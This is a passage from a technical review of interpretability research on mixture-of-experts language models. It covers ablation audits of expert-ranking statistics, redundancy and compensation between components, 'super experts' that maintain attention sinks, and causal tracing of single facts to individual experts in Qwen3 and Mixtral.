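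Beating shuffled scores would show that CEI finds useful experts, but those experts could still help with any difficult text. A second control, with CEI computed on the easy tokens, would test this. If those scores improved TriviaQA just as much, the experts behind the gain would have no special connection to facts.

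## An audit of routing statistics against single-expert ablation

Counterfactual Routing assumes that the router's preferences are a poor guide to which experts matter. Engmann and colleagues tested a broader version of that assumption in a 2026 workshop paper. Engineers who prune MoE models often rank experts by statistics that are easy to collect, such as how often the router selects each one, and delete the lowest-ranked experts. If such a ranking reflects what experts do, ablating a high-ranked expert on a token should raise the loss more than ablating a low-ranked one on the same token.

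### Ablating the highest- and lowest-ranked experts

The audit covered four statistics, each computed over a whole body of text, so an expert has the same value on every token:

| Statistic | What it measures for each expert |
|---|---|
| Utilization rate | Share of tokens on which the router selects it |
| Activation norm | Size of its output |
| Mean routing weight | Average weight on the tokens where it is active |
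| Activation standard deviation | How much its activation varies |

The models were OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. Qwen1.5-MoE is an older Alibaba model that selects four of 60 routed experts per layer and also runs a shared expert. Engmann and colleagues tested each statistic at five layers of each model, from the first MoE layer to the last, which gives 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, or cells.

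For each cell, they took 200 token positions from WikiText-2. Of the experts the router had selected at each position, they set the output of the highest-ranked one to zero and recorded the change in loss, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. The other experts kept their weights and no other expert replaced the ablated one, so this is freezing. They never ablated shared experts.

If ablating the highest-ranked expert raises the loss on a token by 0.05 nats and ablating the lowest-ranked raises it by 0.02, the difference for that token is +0.03. A valid statistic should give reliably positive differences. The audit measured this with Cohen's *d*, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more on 58% of tokens.

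Running twenty tests per model at a threshold of *p* < 0.05 would produce about one false positive by chance. Engmann and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0025. They also ran the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, so a few extreme tokens have less influence on the result. Where the two tests disagreed, they treated the result as noise.

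### No cell passed

None of the 60 cells met both requirements. The largest effect size was 0.222, for activation standard deviation at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, which is above the upper limit of 0.17 given in the workshop abstract by Engmann and colleagues. This effect had a *p*-value of 0.002 on the ordinary *t*-test but 0.036 on the Wilcoxon test, so they rejected it.

As a control, they ranked the active experts by their routing weights on the token itself. This needed only five tests per model, so the threshold was 0.01. Only the last layer of OLMoE passed the *t*-test, with a *d* of 0.231 and a *p*-value of 0.0013. No layer of the other two models came close to passing, and their largest effect was 0.124.

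Engmann and colleagues argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power, since the same procedure found an effect there, also with 200 token positions per layer. But the Wilcoxon *p*-value for that effect was 0.019, which misses the control's own threshold of 0.01, so it would count as noise too under the dual-test rule. If the Wilcoxon threshold were 0.05, the control would pass, but so would the rejected Qwen result, which is almost the same size.

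A failed test also doesn't establish that an effect is zero. The confidence intervals are wide enough that a measured effect of zero is compatible with a true effect of 0.14 in either direction. With 200 tokens, a cell needed a measured *d* of about 0.22 to pass the corrected *t*-test, and a statistic with a true effect of 0.15 would pass only about one time in six. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that no statistic had a reliably positive effect.

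They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent from layer to layer, as one would expect if there were nothing to find. Combining their published figures across layers and models suggests otherwise for some of the statistics:

| Experts ranked by | Range of *d* | Cells with positive *d* | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | −0.095 to +0.157 | 14 of 15 | +0.065 |
| Activation standard deviation | −0.098 to +0.222 | 12 of 15 | +0.060 |
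| Utilization rate | −0.131 to +0.163 | 10 of 15 | +0.032 |
| Mean routing weight | −0.095 to +0.129 | 8 of 15 | +0.009 |
| Routing weight on the token itself | −0.114 to +0.231 | 13 of 15 | +0.079 |

The results for mean routing weight look like pure chance, but those for activation norm are harder to explain that way. If activation norm had no effect and the cells were independent, at least 14 of the 15 cells would be positive only about once in 2,000 times. The cells may not be fully independent, and it's easy to find patterns in a table after seeing the results, but a weak positive relationship seems more likely than none. It would still be little help in predicting which expert matters more on a single token, since an average *d* of 0.065 means the higher-ranked expert matters more on about 53% of tokens.

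A further analysis of Qwen1.5-MoE suggests that routing weights track how much an expert writes to the residual stream better than they track whether the model's prediction depends on that expert. Across experts, routing weight correlated with the size of the change to the residual stream when the expert was ablated, at 0.56 to 0.74 in all five layers. Those changes correlated less strongly with a measure of importance at the logits, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the other four.

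### What the audit implies for pruning

The audit compared only experts that were active on the same token, but the effect of pruning an expert also depends on how many tokens use it. Suppose expert A is active on 1% of tokens and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.05 nats, while expert B is active on 20% and removing it raises the loss by 0.02. A matters more on a token that uses both, but over the whole text, pruning B raises the average loss by 0.004 nats per token and pruning A by only 0.0005. Ranking experts by utilization rate would correctly select A for pruning but would still fail the audit.

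Engmann and colleagues conclude that pruning by routing statistics works because early layers are so redundant that most ways of choosing experts are interchangeable. The audit alone can't establish this explanation, because it leaves out the advantage of choosing experts that few tokens use.

Two studies measured the effects over whole texts or benchmarks, and their results differ. In *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE one at a time. The rise in loss correlated only weakly with either routing weight or token usage, and removing some of the most heavily used experts even lowered the loss.

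Liu and colleagues, however, found that the choice of statistic can matter a great deal when many experts are removed at once. They pruned a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, using web text from C4 to rank them. The model's score on a set of coding tests fell from 87.1% to zero when they pruned the least-used experts, but only to 86.8% when they pruned those with the smallest average output. Yet the two pruned versions had similar averages on multiple-choice tests, 73.2% and 72.7%, so someone who looked only at those tests would have seen little difference between the statistics.

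Usage was informative even for coding when it was counted on code. When Liu and colleagues pruned the quarter of experts least used on code, the model scored 86.2% on coding. Their earlier pruning, based on usage on web text, had removed experts that are seldom used on web text but are important for code. Usage can therefore help identify which experts can be removed for a given kind of text, but it gives little information about which of the experts active on a token matters most.

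### Removing seven of eight active experts

To test for redundancy directly, Engmann and colleagues removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest routing weight. They used 500 token positions for each combination of layer and number removed. These are the mean rises in loss, in nats:

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Four removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
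| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

At the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the right token's log-probability by at most 0.083 nats on average, which is equivalent to dividing its probability by 1.09. At layer 15, the last, the drop was 0.431 nats, equivalent to dividing by 1.54. The experiment didn't cover layers 10 to 14, so it doesn't show where the drop starts to grow.

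The small figures mean that the model could predict most tokens with very little from that layer's experts at that position. The one remaining expert had the lowest routing weight of the eight, and freezing kept its contribution the same, so it didn't take over the work of the other seven. The model may have managed with so little partly because the ablation affected only one position. All eight experts had still run on the earlier tokens, and attention could bring in what they had contributed. This matters for factual recall, because Saynova and colleagues found the clearest effects at the last token of the subject. In "The capital of France is", ablating experts at "is" leaves their contributions at "France" intact.

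Removing the eighth expert as well would help to explain the result. If the loss then jumped, that would suggest the last expert's small contribution had been enough to preserve the prediction, whereas little change would suggest the model didn't need any of the layer's experts at that position.

The increase in loss also varied widely between tokens around these averages. At layer 15, removing seven experts increased the loss by a median of less than 0.02 nats, but the 95th percentile was 2.633 nats, so in one case in twenty the right token became at least about 14 times less probable. The earlier layers had the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a mean of 0.028 nats and a 95th percentile of 0.433 at layer 0, and 0.083 and 0.709 at layer 9. Part of this spread must come from the softmax confound, because the model was more certain of some tokens than of others.

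### When either of two experts is enough

Redundancy can make important experts look useless when an experimenter removes them one at a time. Suppose that experts A and B each add 1 to a signal for "Paris" in the residual stream, and that a later layer produces "Paris" whenever the signal is above 0.5:

| Ablated | Signal | Probability of "Paris" | Effect on the loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.90 | none |
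| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.10 | +2.20 |

Ablating A or B alone has no effect, but ablating both raises the loss by 2.20 nats. Ablating an expert C that did nothing would also have no effect on its own. To tell B from C, the experimenter has to ablate A first, then ablate B and C separately to see which one now matters.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this idea into a general method. They also proved that a perfect backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model, so measuring each component more carefully there can't always solve the problem. Their method ablates each candidate with a chosen set of components present and again with that set removed, then ranks candidates by how much their effect grows.

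They tested it on GPT-2 small, a dense model in which earlier researchers had identified the main components for one task and their backups. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Ablating all three reduced the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28 from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method distinguished the backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they first removed other sets of heads that did similar damage, instead of the original three, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to those three heads.

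Nobody has yet published the same test for experts and facts, but other evidence suggests that experts can replace each other. *UniPool* (2026) reports replacing the router's choices with random ones, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 1.0 to 1.2 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some experts could still matter greatly for a few facts, since an average over five tasks could easily hide their effect.

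Redundancy may also explain why Athmaram and colleagues found no clear effect from removing a religion expert, although promoting such experts strongly raised the probability of religious words. The effect differed by only 0.09 percentage points from that of removing another expert with output of similar size, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24. They propose removing the associated experts from a series of layers as the next test.

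### Compensation by later layers

In the example of A and B, both experts are active before the ablation. Later parts of a network can also change their behavior after an earlier part is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a dense 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind as it completed factual statements. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally suppress the model's top guess, also suppressed it less. The compensation was only partial, but it was enough to make a layer's direct contribution to the answer a poor guide to the harm from ablating it.

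Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for individual attention heads across several model families and on ordinary text. The amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected. Part of the compensation came from the final normalization step, which rescales what remains in the residual stream, and part came from small groups of neurons that had been counteracting the ablated head's output.

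A more recent explanation is that nothing switches on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four dense models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those core neurons gradually from their normal values ($\lambda = 1$) to the values they take on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict. Most followed a straight line:

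$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which always opposes part of the core neurons' signal. Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is −0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.8. The component contributes −1.0 in the intact model, against the verdict, and −0.2 when the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$). This rise of 0.8 would look like compensation for the ablation, but it occurs only because the component no longer has a signal to oppose.

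Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The proportion of counterweights may differ among other components, because Ahmad and colleagues selected ones connected with words for truth and falsity.

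If MoE models work similarly, ablation would underestimate the effect of many experts. If later counterweights cancel 40% of what an expert adds, ablating an expert that raises the logit of "Paris" by 1.0 will lower that logit by only 0.6. Ding and colleagues found that removing some experts lowered the loss, and they suggest that such experts are noisy or harmful. Counterweights would offer another explanation, because removing an expert that restrains an overconfident guess would lower the loss on tokens where the guess is right and raise it where the guess is wrong.

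OLMoE's last layer may be so sensitive partly because no later layer can compensate for what is removed there. But all the detailed evidence on compensation comes from dense models, and the progressive ablation covered only OLMoE. Repeating it on the last layers of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite would be a good test of this explanation.

### Averages over a few tokens

Counterfactual Expert Impact (CEI), the score that Hu and colleagues average over about six tokens per Qwen3 expert, is based on the premise that routing weight is a poor guide to importance. The audit supports this premise, at least among experts active on the same token. It provides no evidence about experts the router didn't select, because Engmann and colleagues didn't run them.

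The uneven effects are a more serious problem. Suppose that ablating an expert raises the loss by 2 nats on 5% of tokens and has no effect on the rest, for a true average of 0.10. A sample of six tokens has a 74% chance of including none of the affected ones, which gives a score of zero. Including exactly one gives a score of 0.33, so no sample of six can score close to the true value. With 200 tokens, the estimate would usually fall between 0.07 and 0.13. The published percentiles are for removing seven experts and testing on ordinary text. The spread for single experts on high-loss tokens could be smaller or larger, and anyone using CEI would need to measure it.

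The dual-test rule is a problem for the same reason. An expert that matters a lot for a few facts and very little for the rest could raise the mean difference while leaving most of the ranks close to random. The *t*-test might then detect the expert while the Wilcoxon test misses it, and the rule would classify a real specialist as noise.

The audit also did not separate factual tokens from others. WikiText-2 contains many names and dates, but the 200 positions in each cell mix them with grammar, punctuation and ordinary word choice. A routing statistic could predict importance on factual tokens and fail on the rest, and the difference would not be visible in the average. The results also don't show whether the one in twenty tokens that depended heavily on OLMoE's last layer were factual tokens, such as names, or others, such as closing brackets.

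Formatting is a real possibility. *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) halved the number of experts that ran on each prompt token and measured the damage to short answers. Most of the damage came from a few tokens at one end of the prompt. In Qwen3 these were the template tokens just before the answer, and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite they were at the start, in the instruction. Restoring all the experts on those few tokens prevented the damage, but restoring them on the same number of tokens scattered through the documents did not. The damage was mostly to the form of the answers, so the tokens most sensitive to missing experts here were ones that guide how the model responds.

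## Super experts, whose removal disables a model

A model can usually lose one expert with little harm, but there are exceptions. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.70 to 59.86, an increase of 1.93 nats in mean loss. Removing three random experts gave a perplexity of 8.71. When Cheng and colleagues froze the half of all experts with the weakest activation, perplexity rose only to 11.23.

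Su and colleagues call these three experts super experts. Layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from zero) contain one each, numbered 68, 92 and 82 respectively. The evidence suggests that they maintain an attention pattern the model relies on for all text, not just for recalling facts, so they would appear essential in a test of factual recall.

### From one large number to an attention sink

An expert's final matrix, the down-projection, produces the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Su and colleagues recorded the largest absolute value in this output for every expert in Qwen3. The super experts reached 744, 540 and 430. The next highest value was 63.5, and 99.5% of experts stayed below about 7.3. The extreme values occur on the first token of the text, where the router gives these experts exceptionally high scores whatever the text is about.

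The researchers then traced each extreme value to a single weight. The three weights all write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, number 940 of 2,048. Zeroing these three of the model's roughly 30 billion weights broke it. When asked to solve 3*x* + 7 = 25, the model mentioned subtracting 7 and then repeated one short phrase over and over.

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the three outputs accumulate there. The result is a massive activation, an entry in the residual stream that is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. When Su and colleagues removed all three super experts, the massive activations disappeared. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a similar process in dense models. One or two early blocks add the large values, the middle blocks hardly change them, and blocks near the end cancel them with equally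 large values of opposite sign. They also explain why so few tokens trigger the process. In the affected coordinates, the feed-forward output is approximately

$$\lambda \, (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, *s* is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. A token whose vector points along *s* gets an enormous output, and most tokens get almost none.

RMSNorm then rescales the vector before the next attention layer. If one of 2,048 entries is 5,000 and the others are around 1, the rescaling turns the large entry into 45 and the others into about 0.009. Almost no information about the token remains, so the attention layer receives nearly the same vector for the first token of every text.

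Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. Attention then sums the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation for sinks, which is that the shares must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the surplus has to go to some token. The first token's constant vector suits this purpose because its key matches most queries and its value vector is small.

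To see what happens when the sink fails, suppose one attention head compares ten tokens. The first has a score of 6 and the others 0.

| | Share of the first token | Combined share of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| With the sink | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| First token's score reduced to 0 | 10% | 90% |

The head had been adding almost nothing to the residual stream, but now it adds a mixture of the other nine tokens, about 41 times as strongly as before. This can happen in many heads and layers at once. The sink in this example loses 90% of its share of attention, and Su and colleagues measured losses of about 90% or more across the layers of Qwen3 after removing the super experts.

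### Evidence for the mechanism, and exceptions

Removing whole experts also removes anything else they do, so it can't by itself show that the large values create the sink. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They removed only the extreme-valued coordinate of expert 68's output, and only on the first three tokens. The sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 onwards. A random change of the same size to the expert's output moved much less attention.

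The order of events also fits, at least in two dense models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia. In Llama, the two appear together.

Not every model depends on this mechanism. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has two super experts, expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17, with outputs above 40,000. But each of its attention heads has a learned option to attend to no token. When Aleksandrov and colleagues removed both super experts, attention to the first token fell from 12.5% to 1.1% in the layers they measured, and nearly half of the lost attention went to that option. The model's score on a task of labelling abusive comments did not fall (0.63 before and 0.66 after, on a scale from 0 to 1).

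Sun and colleagues likewise found that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. Qwen3 needs its super experts because the rest of the network learned to rely on them during training, and a model with a different design could do the same work without any.

### Identifying super experts

Su and colleagues classify expert *e* in layer *l* as a super expert if it meets three conditions:

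$$a_{l,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{l,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\, a_{\max}, \qquad l \in L$$

Here $a_{l,e}$ is the expert's largest absolute output, $P_{99.5}$ is the 99.5th percentile of these values over all experts, $a_{\max}$ is the highest of them, and *L* is the set of layers in which massive activations form. The rule also finds two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (expert 54 in layer 3 and expert 38 in layer 4) and one in Mixtral (expert 3 in layer 1).

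The number of super experts in these three models stayed the same when the researchers varied the percentile from 95 to 99.9 and the fraction of the maximum from 0.07 to 0.10. This result depends on the condition on layers, because at a fraction of 0.07 Qwen3's cutoff would be 52, and the expert with an output of 63.5 would pass on size alone. Some experts in the last layer have unusually large outputs, but removing three of them from Qwen3 gave a perplexity of 8.71.

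Magnitude is also a poor guide to which weights are critical. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* used it to select weights in five more dense models, and zeroing them had no measurable effect.

The same three experts in Qwen3 stood out on English, Chinese, mathematics, code, legal and medical text. They were also the same in the base model and three post-trained versions. Aleksandrov and colleagues independently identified the same three, but found an exception when they used prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors for every attention layer and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. One prefix suppressed all three super experts and the sink, and removing the experts then lowered the task score only from 0.807 to 0.803. Two more training runs with the same recipe kept all three active, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

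Ali and colleagues found the same pair of super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but none in OLMoE or Moonlight. A looser version of the rule flagged one expert in OLMoE, but removing it changed average accuracy by 0.17 points, within the margin of error. Many single-expert ablations use OLMoE, so the small effects they find may not hold in models that have super experts.

Counting how often the router uses each expert would not have identified Qwen3's super experts, because each does its critical work on one token per text. They receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as the average expert. When Aleksandrov and colleagues pruned the least-used half of the experts from two adapted versions of Qwen3, neither model gave any readable answers. When they pruned the same number of experts but kept the super experts, the models scored 0.80 and 0.77, close to their scores of 0.82 and 0.81 before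 pruning.

### Uneven damage

Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router selected them, and tested three models. These are scores before and after:

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 removed | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2 removed | Mixtral 8x7B, 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.61 → 42.38 | 37.83 → 9.78 | 57.32 → 24.34 |
| MMLU | 77.82 → 56.03 | 55.03 → 41.77 | 67.83 → 42.47 |
| BoolQ | 88.72 → 70.73 | 79.79 → 68.62 | 85.02 → 75.66 |
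| ARC-easy | 79.50 → 76.05 | 78.37 → 54.92 | 84.26 → 64.44 |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 8.70 → 59.86 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

Removing the same number of random experts from the same layers, averaged over five runs, changed no benchmark score by more than 1.4 points.

GSM8K scores probably fell most because the model has to write out its working, and each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. If the chance of a mistake rises from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance of writing 200 tokens without one falls from 82% to 13%. On a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank the right option first.

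Long reasoning made the damage nearly total. Removing ten experts from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, cut its average score on five difficult benchmarks from 75.64% to 1.81%. It solved none of the AIME problems, and its score on MATH-500, another mathematics test, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. It typically repeated itself until it reached the length limit. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it scored 5.05%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, so the score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

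Five of those ten were shared experts, which run on every token. A random draw would rarely include one, so the random controls for DeepSeek-R1 don't closely match the ten. The controls for Qwen3 and Mixtral don't have this problem, because neither model has shared experts.

Perplexity was a poor guide to these failures. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, a 0.44-nat increase in loss. By contrast, when *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* zeroed the critical weights of OLMo-7B, a dense model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

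### How a factual test would mislead

Ablating Qwen3's three super experts lowers MMLU accuracy by 21.8 points, compared with 0.02 for random experts from the same layers. The MMLU drop alone is not enough to conclude that these three experts hold much of the model's knowledge.

The other scores are evidence against this. The BoolQ score fell by 18.0 points, even though BoolQ supplies a passage containing the answer. The score on ARC-easy, which requires the model to recall school science, fell by only 3.5. The pattern also changes between models, since the ARC-easy score fell more than the MMLU score in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

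The effect of removing super experts can even differ between experiments on the same model. Ali and colleagues removed the same two experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite as Su and colleagues, but let other experts fill the empty slots. Scores on ARC-easy, ARC-challenge, BoolQ, WinoGrande and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, averaged 14.65 points lower than when random experts were removed from the same layers. Su and colleagues' figures for those five tests give a similar average loss of 15.5 points. On MMLU, however, the loss was 2.51 points in Ali's experiment and 13.3 in Su's. The replacement experts and the way each group ran MMLU may explain some of the difference. Someone relying on MMLU alone could have reached opposite conclusions about these two experts.

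The comment-labelling task is a more direct test because it requires judging a text's tone, with hardly any recall. In seven of the eight versions of Qwen3 that Aleksandrov and colleagues tested, including the original, removing the super experts left the score at 0.328, the score blank answers would get.

An expert that supplied one fact should behave differently from a super expert in several measurements. These are the expected results, assuming that no other expert can replace either one:

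| Measurement | Expert that supplies one fact | Super expert |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the fact, expert ablated at every position | fall | fall |
| Log-odds of grammatical tokens in other texts | hardly change | fall |
| Log-odds of the fact, expert ablated everywhere except the first token | fall | hardly change |
| Attention to the first token after ablation | hardly changes | collapses |
| Effect of ablating random experts from the same layer | small | small |

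The first and last rows are the same for both, so a factual test with same-layer controls can't distinguish them. The controls are still necessary to rule out that removing any expert from such an early layer would do as much harm, but they don't show what the expert does.

The check in the third row takes little compute, but few experiments include it. In "The capital of France is", a super expert has its main effect at the first token. Ablating it only at "is" would probably show no effect, whereas ablating it throughout the prompt could greatly raise the loss on "Paris". If Hu and colleagues masked experts across the whole text when measuring Counterfactual Expert Impact, a super expert could get the full bonus in its layer without storing any rare facts.

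Recording the size of each expert's output helps to find super experts, but not the experts that matter for knowledge. Ali and colleagues compared two ways of pruning half of OLMoE, which differed in about 30 of the experts they removed. One reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, although the two had similar average accuracy over nine tasks. The experts responsible for the difference had outputs of ordinary size, with a median at the 52nd percentile. A topic expert can be even harder to detect by ablation, as Athmaram and colleagues found with their religion expert. A ranking by ablation effect could therefore put super experts at the top and miss the experts that handle particular subjects.

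Some studies, including the one on knowledge localization across languages, leave early layers out of their search. This can avoid super experts in early layers, like Qwen3's, but one of gpt-oss-20b's is in layer 17 of 24. It can also exclude experts that matter for facts, since the experts that affected OLMoE's MMLU score were in the early and middle layers.

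## Tracing single facts through the experts of Qwen3 and Mixtral

Lu and colleagues, who presented their study at EMNLP in October 2026, trace one fact at a time, because averages over a benchmark can't show which expert a single fact depends on. They disrupt a model's processing of a factual prompt, restore one component and measure how much of the right answer's lead returns. In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found an expert that helps with many different facts and does more than the other experts active beside it. In Mixtral 8x7B, the expert they selected by the same rule did not.

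### Causal tracing on one prompt

The prompts come from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts. Each record has a subject, a sentence template, the true answer and a false answer, called the foil. For the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan". The measure is the logit difference $\Delta$, the true answer's logit minus the foil's.

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on the same prompt. The first is intact. In the second, the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens at the input. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, so the model largely loses the information about which road the prompt concerns. The third run repeats the second but replaces one component's output with its saved value from the first. The rescue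 is the rise in $\Delta$ from the second run to the third.

These numbers are invented, but they are close to the averages for Qwen3:

| Run | Logit of "Virginia" | Logit of "Milan" | Difference | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | |
| Subject noised | 13.0 | 11.7 | 1.3 | |
| Noised, one layer's expert output restored | 13.8 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Noised, one expert's contribution restored | 13.4 | 11.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

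Lu and colleagues kept only prompts where both answers are single tokens, the intact difference is at least 1, and the noise lowers it by at least 0.5. They went through 390 records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to find 256 such prompts for each model.

None of these filters removes prompts that give the answer away. In the Virginia example, the answer is the first word of the subject, so the model could copy it without knowing anything about the road. Saynova and colleagues would count this as a shortcut, not as exact recall.

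### How restoring differs from ablating

Restoring a component in a corrupted run tests something different from ablating it in an intact run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains the difference with two simple circuits, one where the model gets the answer if either component A or component B works, and one where it needs both.

| Circuit | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Disable A alone in the intact run |
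|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | answer returns | no effect |
| A and B are both necessary | no effect | answer lost |

Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient, and disabling it tests whether it is necessary. Restoring can therefore find redundant experts that ablation misses, but it can miss experts that work only in combination. In practice, restoring an expert recovers only part of the lost preference, so "sufficient" here means that the expert recovers some of it by itself.

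Restoring a component's output also restores the results of earlier clean processing. The same guide describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the answer, although the neuron needed the head to produce that output. A rescue shows that useful information passed through a component, but the information may have come from somewhere else.

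The size of a rescue may not carry over to the intact model either. An expert that restores 0.5 logits when the subject is noised might matter more or less when it isn't. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that for some simplified connections, patching one component at a time can't detect certain interactions between components. They also tested a pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small. When they held the later head's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one connection in a small dense model.

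The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises combining patching with ablation, prompts held out from the search, and control patches from unrelated states. Lu and colleagues use held-out prompts and control patches, but they do not test whether ablating their selected expert in the intact run harms the answer, so their results concern only sufficiency.

### From a layer to one expert

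Restoring an MoE layer's output doesn't show which of its experts produced the rescue. To separate them, Lu and colleagues define the contribution of expert *e* on input *x* as the layer's output minus its output without that expert:

$$c_e(x) = o(x) - o_{\setminus e}(x)$$

They use freezing, so $c_e$ is simply the expert's output times its routing weight. The patch is the difference between the clean and noised contributions:

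$$\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$$

Suppose an expert contributes (0.9, −0.1) in the clean run and (0.4, 0.1) in the noised run. Its patch is the clean contribution minus the noised one, (0.5, −0.2), which the experimenters add to the layer's output in the noised run. If the noise makes the router drop the expert, the noised contribution is zero and the patch is the whole clean contribution. A patch can therefore reflect a change in the expert's routing weight, a change in its output, or both.

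All these interventions take place at the final position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. This avoids a problem with the super experts, whose main effect is on the first token.

Lu and colleagues used half of each model's 256 prompts for discovery and the other half for validation. On the 128 discovery prompts, they chose the layer with the largest average rescue. Within that layer, they considered only experts active in the clean run on at least 64 of the prompts, and took the one with the highest average rescue. They then kept the layer and expert fixed and measured the effects on the 128 validation prompts.

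The 64-prompt rule keeps an expert from ranking first because of one or two lucky cases, but it also excludes any expert that serves only a few facts. A Qwen3 layer runs eight experts per prompt, or 1,024 selections over 128 prompts, so at most 16 of its 128 experts could reach 64. An expert that the router selects only for prompts about French cities would never be a candidate, however important it was for those prompts.

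For each validation prompt, the researchers also patched control experts active in the same layer, three for Qwen3 and one for Mixtral. Specificity is the selected expert's rescue minus the controls' average rescue.

### Expert 69 in Qwen3

The search selected layer 44 of Qwen3's 48 layers. Restoring that layer's expert output on the validation prompts raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average, compared with 0.592 for the next-best layer. The selected expert, expert 69, had a rescue of 0.463, about half of the layer's total. Its specificity was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.276 to 0.533.

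The controls therefore averaged a rescue of about 0.063. Seven experts at that level would add up to 0.44, almost exactly the part of the layer's rescue that expert 69 doesn't supply. The other experts together do nearly as much as expert 69, though each does little. Expert 69 had the largest rescue of the active experts on 53 of the 115 prompts where the researchers could rank them all.

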